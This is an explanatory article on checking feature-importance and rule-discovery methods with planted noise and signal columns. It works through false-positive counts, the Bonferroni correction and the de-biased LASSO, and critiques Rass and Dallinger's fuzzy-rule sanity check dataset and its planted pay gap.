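# Planted noise and signal columns as a test of explanation and rule-discovery methods

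## What planted columns are and how to read the result

A planted column is a column that a tester adds to a data table, or generates along with the table, so that the tester knows its true relation to the outcome. Testers use planted columns to check explanation methods, which report the variables or rules that account for an outcome or for a trained model's predictions. These reports are hard to check on real data because nobody knows the right answers.

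A minimal version has 200 rows. Ten of its columns hold random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely (a uniform distribution). A program draws them without regard to the outcome or to each other, which makes them noise columns. An eleventh column, the signal column, also runs from 0 to 1, but it sets the outcome by a rule: the outcome is three times the signal, plus a small random error with a standard deviation (typical size) of 0.1. A few rows might look like this:

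| noise 1 | noise 2 | … | noise 10 | signal | outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.07 | … | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.79 |
| 0.91 | 0.55 | … | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 0.13 | 0.76 | … | 0.40 | 0.91 | 2.77 |

The error makes it possible to test the noise columns for significance. If the rule held exactly, a regression would fit the table perfectly and leave no variation to judge those columns against.

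The tester then runs the explanation method, which should report the noise columns as not significant and the signal column as having a large effect. Reporting a noise column as important or significant is a false positive, and reporting a signal column as unimportant or not significant is a miss. The two error rates have to be read together, because a method that flags nothing has no false positives and one that flags everything has no misses. The design is simple enough to ship with software, as Rass and Dallinger (2025) did with their "sanity check" dataset in *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*.

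### Coefficients, p-values and importance scores

A regression predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the columns, and a coefficient is the weight on one column. In the table above, the signal's fitted coefficient should be close to 3 and those of the noise columns close to 0, though rarely exactly 0. The size of a coefficient also depends on the column's units. If the tester records the signal in percent, from 0 to 100, its coefficient falls to about 0.03 even though the relation is unchanged, so the sizes of coefficients can be compared only when the columns are on a common scale.

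The p-value takes the uncertainty of the estimate into account. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar give the American Statistical Association's informal definition, which is the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary equal to or more extreme than the one observed. For a noise column, the p-value is how often a column with no effect would get a coefficient at least this far from zero, relative to its uncertainty. The tester calls the result significant if the p-value is below a cut-off called the significance level, usually 0.05. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that the two numbers are different, because the tester fixes the cut-off before seeing the data and computes the p-value afterwards.

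People with statistical training routinely misinterpret p-values. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found that many mistook the p-value for the probability of a hypothesis. Planted columns make this mistake easy to see because the tester knows which columns are noise and which are signal. A column the tester drew at random is certain to be noise even if its p-value is 0.03, and a planted signal column is still a signal if its p-value is 0.40.

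Many methods give each column an importance score instead of a coefficient or p-value. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes this score as a value based on the column's influence on prediction performance. To calculate permutation importance, a common example, researchers fit the model once, measure its error, shuffle one column's values among the rows, measure the error again and take the difference (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, *xplainfi*, 2026). In the example table, shuffling the signal column raises a good model's average squared error from about 0.01 to about 1.5, while shuffling a noise column barely changes it.

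A noise column can still score slightly above zero, however, and the score alone doesn't show how high a column must score to count as important. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) reports this problem in a synthetic table of 4,000 rows where the outcome was independent of the sensitive columns (age, sex and race). The paper measured how much a column's importance differed for a subgroup. The average difference was above zero because the measure takes absolute values, so every chance deviation counts as positive.

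### How many false positives to expect

Even a sound test sometimes flags a noise column. A significance level of 0.05 means that a column with no effect has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. With k noise columns and one test for each, the expected number of false positives is 0.05k, which is 0.5 for ten columns and 1 for twenty.

Each test has a 0.95 probability of avoiding a false positive, so k independent tests have a 0.95^k probability of producing none and a 1 − 0.95^k probability of producing at least one. *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data* calculates this as 40% for ten tests, and *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* gives 64% for twenty variables with no real difference between two groups. *Hypothetico‐Deductive Reasoning in Direct Oral Anticoagulant Trial Meta‐Analyses* counted the tests in meta-analyses of blood-thinning drugs and found a median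 of 10 and a maximum of 67. If no effect were real and the tests were independent, 67 tests would produce at least one false positive 97% of the time. Only 2.2% of the meta-analyses described any attempt to manage that risk.

Methods that build rules out of columns run more tests than the table has columns. Suppose a program divides each column, and the outcome, into low, medium and high, and writes an if-then rule for every pairing. One noise column then yields nine rules and ten yield ninety, with 4.5 false positives to expect at the 0.05 level. (Rules from the same column overlap, so the formula for "at least one" no longer applies, but the expected count does.)

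The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Etymologia* (2015) gives an example with five comparisons, where the risk of at least one chance finding is up to 25% if each is tested at 0.05 and at most 5% if each is tested at 0.01. Ten tests would need a level of 0.005, and twenty would need 0.0025. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. For ten independent tests, the actual risk is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%, slightly under the 5% target.

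The stricter cut-off also causes more misses, because the signal column has to clear it too. *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* objects that a variable may be significant when a researcher tests five variables but not when the researcher tests twenty. Similarly, adding noise columns to a table can turn a detected signal into a miss even though the signal column is unchanged. Burk and colleagues suggest choosing the correction by purpose. They point to Bonferroni-type methods when avoiding any false positive takes priority. For exploration, they think it is often enough to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among everything the method flags.

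### What a run without flags proves

A calibrated method's actual error rate matches its stated level. If it tests ten noise columns per table at 0.05 without correction, it should flag none in 59.9% of tables, exactly one in 31.5% and two or more in 8.6%. Across a hundred such tables, it should flag about fifty of the thousand noise columns. If a method flags none of the thousand, it is not working at its stated level.

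A single table with no flags is much harder to interpret. It may be luck, which produces such a table 60% of the time in this example. The method may be stricter than its stated level, in which case it probably also misses weak signals. Or a filter may have removed the noise columns before any testing. LASSO, a regression that penalizes the absolute size of coefficients, sets many of them to zero, and a program that drops the corresponding columns never computes p-values for them. The output looks equally clean, but the run has tested the filter and not the p-values.

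Running the method on many tables and recording every p-value can separate these cases. For a column with no effect, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of them should land in each tenth of the range. Too many near 1 suggest a strict method, and too many near 0 suggest a lax one. A filter leaves some p-values missing. An excess near 0 is more informative here than in ordinary research, where, as Greenland and colleagues point out, a small p-value never shows which of the assumptions behind its calculation is wrong. A noise column has no effect by construction, so if small p-values keep appearing far more often than they should, some other assumption or the code must be wrong.

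To decide how many tables to use, the tester can calculate an upper bound on the method's failure rate. Suppose the tester defines a failure in advance, such as any noise column flagged after a Bonferroni correction, then runs the method on r fresh tables and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of r clean runs is (1 − q)^r. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound, q = 1 − 0.05^(1/r).

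| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One clean run therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a method that fails on nineteen tables in twenty. After a longer series of r clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/r. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this approximation for series of more than 30 cases to surgeons who had seen no complications and might assume the risk was zero.

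Each run needs a newly generated table, because rerunning a deterministic program on the same file gives the same answer and adds no evidence. The bound applies only to tables generated the same way, with the same number of rows and the same distributions, and only when the method's settings are unchanged.

Once some failures have occurred, the tester can estimate their rate with a standard error of the square root of p(1 − p)/R, where p is the rate and R the number of runs. For a true rate of 5%, that is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 runs and 1 point with 500. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) gives 10,000 repetitions as the number needed to hold the standard error to half a point in the worst case, a rate of 50%. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a preregistered simulation study, used 100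 to 500 runs per method, set those numbers from a pilot before the main runs, and never redrew a table. Fixing the number of runs in advance and keeping every table matters at least as much as the number itself, because generating tables until one comes out clean makes the bound meaningless.

### Signals of graded strength

Noise columns alone cannot show whether a method misses real effects. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* therefore used the table already described to confirm that the method made no false discovery, and a second table, with the outcome changed for one subgroup, to confirm that the method found the effect.

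A signal that almost completely determines the outcome, like the one in the opening example, is a very weak test because nearly any working method will find it. The columns that matter in real data tend to have weaker signals, and a method that finds every overwhelming signal can still miss most of the moderate ones. A non-significant result does not show whether a signal was absent or missed. Greenland and colleagues warn that in a small study even large effects may be "drowned in noise".

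The remedy is to plant signals of several strengths and see where detection begins to fail. Take the same 200 rows and ten noise columns, raise the standard deviation of the random error from 0.1 to 1, and vary the true coefficient of the signal. An ordinary regression then detects the signal about this often:

| True coefficient | Detected at level 0.05 | Detected at level 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17% | 3% |
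| 0.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 55% |
| 1 | 98% | 87% |

The right-hand column uses the Bonferroni level for ten tests. At a coefficient of 0.5, the correction lowers the chance of detecting the signal from about 50% to about 20%. No method could find that signal every time, so it makes sense to judge a new method by comparing it with a plain regression on the same tables.

A table can also contain several signal columns. *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2024) generated 10,000 rows with 20 independent columns, each between 0 and 1, and computed a yes-or-no outcome from their weighted sum. The weights rose in equal steps, with column 20 weighted twenty times as heavily as column 1. The correct ranking of all 20 columns is therefore known, and a method can get it partly right. The columns with the lowest weights are hard to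 detect. If the columns all have the same spread, column 20 accounts for about 14% of the variation in the weighted sum and column 1 for about 0.03%, so a method that cannot tell column 1 from noise has not done badly.

### Related in the data, or used by the model

A planted column can test either whether a method recovers relations in the data or whether it correctly describes a trained model. The two tests can give different results for a noise column. Such a column has no relation to the outcome in the process that generated the table, but in any 200 rows it will correlate slightly with the outcome by chance, and a flexible model may use that correlation. An explanation method that then gives the column some importance describes the model correctly but misrepresents how the data were generated.

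The tester can check whether the model uses the planted column by changing only that column's values and seeing whether any prediction changes. Shuffling the model's weights is a different check, of whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of its synthetic tables with a neural network built by hand to compute the intended rule, so a bad explanation cannot be the result of poor training.

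The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and they deliberately left out body mass index. They then computed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the columns by averaging each column's contribution over every order in which the columns could be added. The calculation has to fill in values for the columns not yet added. When the filled-in values ignored the correlations between columns, body mass index scored zero, as it should for a column the model doesn't use. When the values respected those correlations, body mass index received importance because it is correlated with columns the model does use.

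Chen and colleagues do not declare either version correct. For a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, the score that is true to the model worked much better. For biology, they ran what amounts to a planted-signal test. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. The score that is true to the data recovered more of the 40. The two versions differ only where columns are correlated, which is a good reason to draw noise columns independently of every other column as well as of the outcome.

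Even "related in the data" has more than one meaning. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, list the senses in which a column can be irrelevant and show with small examples that a column can be irrelevant in one sense but not in another. If two columns are exact copies and the outcome is their average, either copy is superfluous once the other is present, yet the formula uses both. If two columns are independent coin flips and the outcome is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, neither column alone is related to the outcome, but together they determine it completely. A method that screens columns one at a time will miss both. Such a method can also miss suppressor variables, which have no relation to the outcome themselves but improve prediction by cancelling noise in another column.

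Independent noise is the only easy case. Raskutti and colleagues ran simulations with six structured columns and twelve noise columns, and they could count the twelve as irrelevant in every sense on their list. They knew the model didn't use the noise columns because they took the true formula as the model. If they had trained a model on the table instead, they would have had to check whether it used them.

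## The sanity check dataset for rule-oriented regression

Rass and Dallinger built their tool to search training data for patterns that a model should not learn, such as lower pay for women. The user writes a suspected pattern as an if-then rule ("if gender is female then salary is low") or lets the program generate rules from the table's columns. The program turns each rule into a column of numbers, fits a regression on those columns and gives each rule a coefficient and a p-value. They compare this to hypothesis testing and want the rules chosen before anyone sees the data, because a good fit is weak evidence for a rule that was written to match the data.

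The sanity check dataset tests this whole chain at once, so its result depends on steps well before the p-values. Some of those steps can remove a noise column without testing it.

### How a rule becomes a column of numbers

The program first divides the range of each numeric column into overlapping terms, by default three (low, medium and high), though the user can choose up to seven. In fuzzy logic, a value can be high to a degree between 0 and 1, called its membership, rather than simply high or not. The program reads the membership in each term off a triangle that peaks at one point of the range and falls to zero on either side. The triangles are evenly spaced and overlap so that a value's memberships add up to about 1.

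In a simple arrangement for a column running from 0 to 1, "low" peaks at 0, "medium" at 0.5 and "high" at 1, and each triangle falls to zero at the neighbouring peaks. A value of 0.8 is then medium to degree 0.4 and high to degree 0.6.

The membership of the value in the rule's condition is the rule's activation. If the rule has two conditions, the program takes the smaller of the two memberships. It then needs a number for the "then" part, and for this it uses the point where the triangle of the outcome's term is highest (the "middle of maxima" if the top is flat). It multiplies that number by the activation. Take a record in which the data column is 0.8, a noise column is 0.7 and the outcome, which also runs from 0 to 1, is 0.8:

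| Rule | Activation | Number for the "then" part | Value of the rule's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| if data is medium then outcome is medium | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| if data is high then outcome is high | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| if data is high and noise 1 is high then outcome is high | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

The regression predicts the outcome as an intercept plus a weighted sum of these functions. If each of the two rules about the data column alone has a coefficient of 1 and everything else has 0, the prediction for this record is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, which is exactly right. The same coefficients are right for every other record, because half the medium membership plus the high membership always equals the value itself. For a given rule, the program can also list the ten records where the rule's share of the contributions is largest. This share is the size of the rule's contribution divided by the total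 size of all contributions, which is 75% for the high rule in this record.

The "then" part enters the regression only as a multiplier. Assuming the number for each term is the peak of its triangle, the rule "if data is medium then outcome is high" has the value 0.4 for this record instead of 0.2, so a coefficient of 0.5 on it has the same effect as a coefficient of 1 on the correctly worded rule. The fit is the same either way, so it can't be used to determine which wording is true.

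### The filters before the test

The program applies several filters to the generated rules before it computes any p-value. One filter uses a priority score, a weighted sum mainly of support and leverage. To calculate these, the program temporarily assigns each value to the term where its membership is highest, so 0.8 counts as high. A rule's support is the share of records in which both its "if" part and its "then" part are true. Its leverage is the support minus the share expected if the two parts were independent, which is the share of records where the "if" part is true times the share where the "then" part is true.

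In the arrangement above, a uniform column is low in a quarter of the records, medium in half and high in a quarter. If the outcome copies the data column, the rule "if data is high then outcome is high" has a support of 0.25 and a leverage of 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The corresponding rule for a noise column has a support of 0.0625 and a leverage of zero, apart from chance variation. Dallinger's documentation of the program, *Fuzzy-Regression XAI*, gives example settings that weight support by 1 and leverage by 10 and drop every rule with a priority below 0.04. With these settings, the true rule has a priority of about 2.1 and the noise rule about 0.06.

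This filter removes the wrongly worded rule "if data is medium then outcome is high". The rule is never true in such a table, so its support is 0, its leverage is −0.125 and its priority is −1.25. Without the filter, the LASSO would select this rule over the correct one, because the wrong rule gives the same fit with half the coefficient and therefore half the penalty. According to the documentation, the filter is off by default.

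The program also removes rules whose functions are nearly identical on every record, keeping the one with the higher priority, so two functions that are multiples of each other can both stay. The program has a separate check for linear dependence, but the example settings disable it.

The last filter is a LASSO fit, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rass and Dallinger drop rules with a coefficient below 10^-8, but the sample log in the documentation shows a cut-off of 10^-5. They had tried a simpler method, letting the LASSO choose the rules and then running an ordinary regression with standard tests on those. This produced either very few or very many significant rules, so they switched to a test designed for the LASSO.

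### P-values from the de-biased LASSO

The LASSO penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, so the estimates do not follow the normal distribution around the true value that ordinary p-values require. The tool corrects for this with the method from *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models* (van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2013), which estimates how far the penalty has pulled each coefficient and adds that amount back.

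If a single column is scaled so that its average square is 1, and ordinary least squares would give it a coefficient of 0.5, the LASSO returns 0.4 with λ = 0.1 in the scaling that van de Geer and colleagues use. The LASSO's predictions are then too small in magnitude, and its residuals still correlate with the column. The average product of the residuals and the column is 0.1, the amount the penalty removed, so adding it to the LASSO coefficient restores 0.5. Smith (2026) explains in *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* that the added term can offset the penalty's shrinkage because it is proportional to the slope of the penalty at the LASSO solution.

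The de-biased LASSO can test columns that the LASSO has discarded. For example, the LASSO sets the coefficient of a noise column to zero when its least-squares value is 0.06, but the column's correlation with the residual is still 0.06, so the de-biased estimate is also 0.06. With 1,000 rows and a random error of standard deviation 1, the standard error is about 0.032 and the p-value about 0.06. The tool doesn't test discarded rules this way, because it drops them first.

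With many columns, the correction also has to separate each column from the others. Dezeure, Bühlmann and colleagues (2014), in *High-Dimensional Inference*, start from a fact about ordinary regression. To get the coefficient of column X_j, one can regress X_j on all the other columns, keep the part Z_j that they fail to predict, and compute

(Y · Z_j) / (X_j · Z_j),

where Y is the outcome and the dot means multiplying row by row and adding up. If there are more columns than rows, the other columns predict X_j perfectly and Z_j is zero. The remedy is to run this side regression with a LASSO too, which always leaves something over. The leftover part is then not quite free of the other columns, and their effects leak into the estimate. The method estimates the leak as the sum over the other columns k of β̂_k (X_k · Z_j) / (X_j · Z_j), where β̂_k is the original LASSO coefficient, and subtracts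 it. What remains is approximately normal around the true coefficient, so dividing it by its standard error gives a p-value.

van de Geer and colleagues prove this under conditions that fuzzy rules strain. The number of real effects has to be small compared with √n / log p, for n rows and p columns. That ratio is about 5.5 for 1,000 rows and 315 rules, and the copied data column needs only two rules, so the sanity check is probably safe on this count (the condition describes behaviour in very large tables and does not give a sharp limit). The columns must also not be linear combinations of one another, even in the population from which the rows come. Rule functions break this condition by design. The memberships of a value add up to 1, so the outcome in the example is also 0.5 plus half the high membership minus half the low membership, with no medium rule at all. A true rule can therefore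 fail the test for a perfectly good reason.

Rules with the same "if" part are even harder to assess separately. In a variant of the artificial salary data, four rules beginning "if gender is male" have p-values of 0.87, 0.84, 0.009 and 0.17. Because a record either has that gender or doesn't, the four functions are exact multiples of one another, and their effects cannot be separated using the data. The coefficients of such rules are therefore not separately meaningful, even though, as Rass and Dallinger correctly note, the method needs no matrix inverse and can handle more rules than records.

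Simulation results are more reassuring when the columns are well behaved. Smith repeated part of the study behind a closely related version of the method and found that this version controlled the false positive rate. The version by van de Geer and colleagues detected weak signals more often in idealised settings, with no loss of error control, but performed less well with complex correlations. Dezeure and colleagues compared a wider range of methods and judged that some more stable ones controlled false positives somewhat more reliably than those with the best theoretical power.

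Correlation between columns can make estimates of real effects much less reliable. *Debiased Inference via Posterior Corrections for High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports that, in one setting with 100 correlated columns, the 95% confidence interval of the de-biased LASSO contained a true coefficient of 1 in only 59% of 1,000 simulated tables. This result concerns signal columns and is not direct evidence about noise columns, but overlapping rules are correlated columns of this sort.

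### The test and its result

Rass and Dallinger's sanity check dataset has several columns of uniform random numbers and one column called "data", whose values map onto the outcome terms by the identity function, so low data goes with a low outcome, medium with medium and high with high. They wanted to see whether the method reports random variables as not significant when another variable determines the outcome.

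The rules that matched how the authors had made the data were significant, and the rules containing random variables were not. The matching rules also had coefficients at least ten times as large.

The paper does not report the number of rows or noise columns, the p-values, the value of λ, the number of terms or the number of conditions allowed per rule. It does not mention random error in the outcome or repetition with new tables. It also does not report how many noise rules the filters removed and how many reached the test. The comparison of coefficients suggests that at least some noise rules kept a nonzero coefficient and so passed the LASSO filter.

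If this was a single run, the bound from the previous section applies, so almost any failure rate is still possible. The missing settings matter at least as much, because they determine how many chances the method had to fail.

### How many false positives to expect from the noise rules

Suppose the dataset had four noise columns and the program used its defaults of three terms and at most two conditions. A single noise column yields nine rules, as in the previous section, so four columns yield 36. The six pairs of noise columns each have 3 × 3 combinations of terms and three possible "then" parts, which adds 162 rules, for a total of 198 built from noise alone. If the program tests all of them at the 0.05 level without correction, about 10 should be significant.

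The data column adds 9 rules on its own and 108 more in combination with a noise column. The table gives an example of each kind, along with its correlation with the outcome and its priority under the settings in the documentation. The figures are expected values for a large dataset in which the outcome copies the data column.

| Kind of rule | Number | Example (each ends "then outcome is high") | Correlation with outcome | Priority |
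|---|---|---|---|---|
| data column alone | 9 | if data is high | 0.89 | 2.1 |
| one noise column | 36 | if noise 1 is high | 0 | 0.06 |
| two noise columns | 162 | if noise 1 is high and noise 2 is high | 0 | 0.02 |
| data and noise column | 108 | if data is high and noise 1 is high | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Finding no false positives among the 198 tested rules would be surprising, but less so than if the rules were independent. They have only 66 different "if" parts, and the three rules that share each part are multiples of each other, so false positives will tend to occur together. Sixty-six independent tests would produce no false positives about 3% of the time, and the overlap between terms raises that figure further.

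A clean result has more ordinary explanations. With the priority settings in the documentation, 120 of the 198 noise rules have an expected priority below 0.04, nearly always because two conditions and a "then" part are rarely true together. The other 78 would produce about four false positives. In a table of 1,000 rows, chance moves the priority of a one-condition noise rule by about 0.06 in either direction, so it partly determines which rules are kept. The authors' salary data evidently contained a column called RANDOM. Dallinger's sample log for that data lists rules that the program removed for low priority without computing a p-value, such as "if Experience is low and RANDOM is verylow then Salary is verylow".

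The LASSO penalty can have an even larger effect. In the earlier example of a single noise column with 1,000 rows and an error of standard deviation 1, a coefficient has to exceed about 0.062 to be significant. With λ = 0.1, the LASSO sets every estimate below 0.1 to zero, and the program never tests it. The false positive rate then drops from 5% to about 0.16%, so 198 such columns would give 0.3 false positives on average instead of 10. A real effect with an estimate below 0.1 would also be removed. These figures assume that the penalty is added to the average squared error. The formula in the paper adds it to the sum of squared errors, where a λ of 1 would remove only estimates below 0.0005 and so have almost no effect. Without knowing λ and the scaling, a reader cannot tell whether a low number of false positives reflects a well-calibrated test or a penalty that removed the noise columns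 before they were tested.

A correction for the number of tests would also explain the result. Rass and Dallinger recommend a correction such as Bonferroni and suggest basing it on the number of rules that survive the near-zero filter. That number is too small because the tool selects and tests rules on the same rows. Dezeure and colleagues count only the selected columns, but in a procedure that selects them on one half of the rows and tests them on the other half. For the tool, the safer divisor is the number of rules it started with.

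The question also matters for the tool's other results. With default settings, the tool found 433 significant rules in the Boston housing data, which has 506 rows and thirteen predictors of house values. The same counting gives 2,223 candidate rules for that table. If none were real and the program tested them all, about 111 would be significant by chance. The ratio √n / log p is about 3 for this table, so if anything close to 433 rules have real effects of their own, the conditions that justify the p-values are far from met.

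To see what effect the p-values have, a tester can leave the priority filter off, lower λ and count the noise rules that reach the test. A tester could also get the noise rules past the priority filter by putting them on the program's whitelist, which is for rules the user wants to keep.

### Rules that join the data column to a noise column

The 108 mixed rules are the hardest part of this test. One of them is "if data is high and noise 1 is high then outcome is high". Its activation is the smaller of the two memberships, so it is above zero only when the data column is above 0.5, and in those records the outcome is also above 0.5. The rule's function therefore has a correlation of 0.48 with the outcome, although the noise column contributes nothing. In a table of 200 rows, a test of that correlation on its own would give a p-value far below 0.001.

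Such a p-value would not be an error. The mixed rule is true in every record it covers, since the outcome is high whenever the data column is high, whatever the value in the noise column. The rule is null in the narrower sense that its true coefficient is zero once the model contains the simpler rules that reproduce the outcome from the data column. Raskutti and colleagues draw the same distinction between senses of irrelevance, but for columns instead of rules.

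Whether a mixed rule should be significant therefore depends on which other rules are in the regression. If some of the simple rules are missing, because a filter removed them or the user's list never contained them, the mixed rule can act as a proxy for them, and a small p-value is then correct for that regression. The priority filter does not protect against mixed rules, so any protection would have to come from the LASSO or the p-values. The filter fails because a mixed rule gets much of its leverage from the data column. In the example, the mixed rule scores 0.53, about eight times as much as a one-condition noise rule.

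Rass and Dallinger write that the rules containing random variables were not significant. Taken literally, this includes the mixed rules, which would be the most informative part of the result. A method that only ranked rules by their correlation with the outcome would handle the 198 noise rules about as well as any other method, but it would flag the 72 mixed rules in which the data column is low or high. A method that leaves those out must weigh the rules against each other. However, the paper does not report the mixed rules separately, so it is unclear how many the program tested or whether it generated any.

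### What a tenfold coefficient means

A rule's "then" part sets the units of its coefficient. Suppose the outcome runs from 10 to 100 and its terms "low", "medium" and "high" peak at 10, 55 and 100. A rule that adds 5 to the prediction at full activation needs a coefficient of 0.5 if it ends in "outcome is low", about 0.09 for "medium" and 0.05 for "high". The largest coefficient is ten times the smallest, although the effects are identical. When the outcome runs from 0 to 1, as in the worked example, "low" peaks at 0, so rules with that ending add nothing to the prediction.

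The number of conditions has a similar effect. A rule's function varies less with two noise conditions than with one (a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.32 in the example), so the same chance correlation with the outcome gives the two-condition rule a coefficient about 1.7 times as large.

Scaling all the rule functions to the same spread before the fit would remove both effects, but the paper does not mention doing this. It is also unclear from the published numbers whether it was done. In Dallinger's sample output the intercept is 10.4, although the settings keep only salaries between 25,000 and 85,000. That is roughly the natural logarithm of 34,000, so the program may have fitted the logarithm of the salary. Alternatively, the penalty, which covers the intercept in the paper's formula, may have shrunk the intercept almost to zero.

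Even on a common scale, the ratio would depend on the table as much as on the method. Suppose the true coefficient is 1, the table has 200 rows, and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.1. An ordinary regression on a single one-condition noise rule then typically gives a chance coefficient of about 0.02, and the true coefficient is about 45 times larger. With a standard deviation of 1, the ratio falls to 4.5.

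The sanity check dataset apparently had no random error, which made its signal the easiest kind to find. An exact fit would need no noise rules. If some noise rules still had coefficients up to a tenth of the true ones, the likely causes are the penalty, a fit that stopped before converging, or detail lost when the program turned values into terms. Dallinger's sample run on the salary data did stop early, after 10,000 iterations.

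A large coefficient does not make a rule statistically significant. Among the Boston rules, "if LSTAT is high then MEDV is low" (a large share of lower-status residents goes with low house values) has a coefficient of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.53. The rule that very low property tax goes with very high house values has a coefficient of only 0.90 but a p-value of 0.006. Rass and Dallinger attribute the first result to a large standard error, as one would expect for a rule that overlaps with many others. Dezeure and colleagues describe the same problem for highly correlated variables, which can be significant as a group even when none is significant alone.

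### What the authors use the check for

Rass and Dallinger return to the dataset when discussing rules that contradict each other, such as two rules that draw different conclusions about salary from the same condition. Such contradictions can point to a fault in the data, but they can also arise because the user defined the terms badly or supplied too few rules. Rass and Dallinger therefore recommend a sanity check on artificial data before the real analysis. They do not present the dataset as a measurement of error rates.

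The check can do this well because badly chosen terms will distort even a very strong signal. Dallinger advises users to remove outliers because the program spaces the terms evenly over the whole range. Suppose the data column and the outcome lie between 0 and 1 in all records but one, where both are 10. Medium now peaks at 5, and every ordinary value counts as low. The rule "if data is low then outcome is low" is true in nearly every record, so its leverage is almost zero, and no ordinary record supports a rule about medium or high values. Under the example priority settings, the program would discard most of the rules that could express the signal, even though the outcome is still an exact copy of the data column. If a tester plants such a copy and the program does not recover it, the terms need work.

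Planting a copied column doesn't show whether a rule set is too small, because rules with one condition are enough to reproduce it. By default, the program generates rules with at most two conditions. To test whether two are enough, the tester has to plant an outcome that depends on a combination of columns, such as one that is high only when three columns are all high.

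## A planted pay gap that acts through another column

In the sanity check dataset, the data column determines the outcome directly. Rass and Dallinger also built the biased salaries dataset, in which gender affects pay only through experience. The Python script that generates it gives women less experience on average and sets higher salaries for people with more experience, so women earn less.

The script also raises pay for a better grade average and a more reputable university, and it makes certain hiring managers favour people whose gender the table records as "other". Rass and Dallinger describe these rules without giving amounts, so a reader can tell which columns the tool should find but not how large its coefficients should be.

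Rass and Dallinger had the program generate rules from every column. With λ at 0.1 and the LASSO fit limited to 1,000 iterations, it returned "if gender is female then salary is low" as a significant rule. They count this as a rediscovery of the planted gap, but note that gender does not cause the gap directly. The rule is a success or a false positive depending on which effect of gender the tool is supposed to find.

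### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose men average 12 years of experience and women 8, and each year adds 1,000 to a salary. The definitions that Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives for total, direct and indirect effects then lead to these values:

| Effect of being a woman | What changes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| total | gender, and experience along with it | −4,000 |
| direct | gender only; people keep the experience they would have as men | 0 |
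| indirect | experience only; people stay men but get the experience they would have as women | −4,000 |

A regression of salary on gender alone correctly estimates the total effect, giving a coefficient of −4,000 for women. Adding experience to the regression changes this coefficient to 0, which is the correct estimate of the direct effect.

The tool's regression contains rules about experience as well as gender, so its coefficients are closer to direct effects. If it worked perfectly on this table, the rule about women would not be significant. Rass and Dallinger count the rule's significance as a success, but it is a false positive if the target is the direct effect. If the target is the total effect, a tool that reported only the experience rules would have missed the pay gap. Either output can pass unless the tester chooses the target beforehand.

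The law may determine which effect a method should measure. Pearl quotes a US appeals court that asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". This question concerns the direct effect, and by this standard the script does not discriminate against women. A total effect can also hide a direct one. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which can themselves cause thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled out, a method that measures total effects would be right to report no effect.

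Outside linear models, the direct effect may depend on the values chosen for the other columns. In the salary table, for example, being of the third gender raises pay under certain hiring managers and presumably has no effect under the rest.

Splitting the effect into direct and indirect parts may still not settle what counts as bias. In a hiring example from *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), gender can affect hiring directly, through education, or through a hobby. The survey treats the effect through education as fair, so it adds up only the other two, which it treats as unfair. Rass and Dallinger face a similar choice, since they call it ethical to pay for experience but unethical to presume that women have less of it. In *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects*, Peña (2023) concludes that existing measures of indirect effect suit only some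 cases.

Other synthetic tests define the right answer in advance, but not all in the same way. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), the outcome is X₁X₃ + X₂X₄, and X₄ depends partly on X₁ and X₂. The stated answer gives X₁ and X₂ more influence than X₃ and X₄. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) compares a method's scores with each column's causal effect on the outcome, and criticizes a version of Shapley values for giving a root cause no more credit than the column that depends on it. By these standards, gender should get credit in the salary table.

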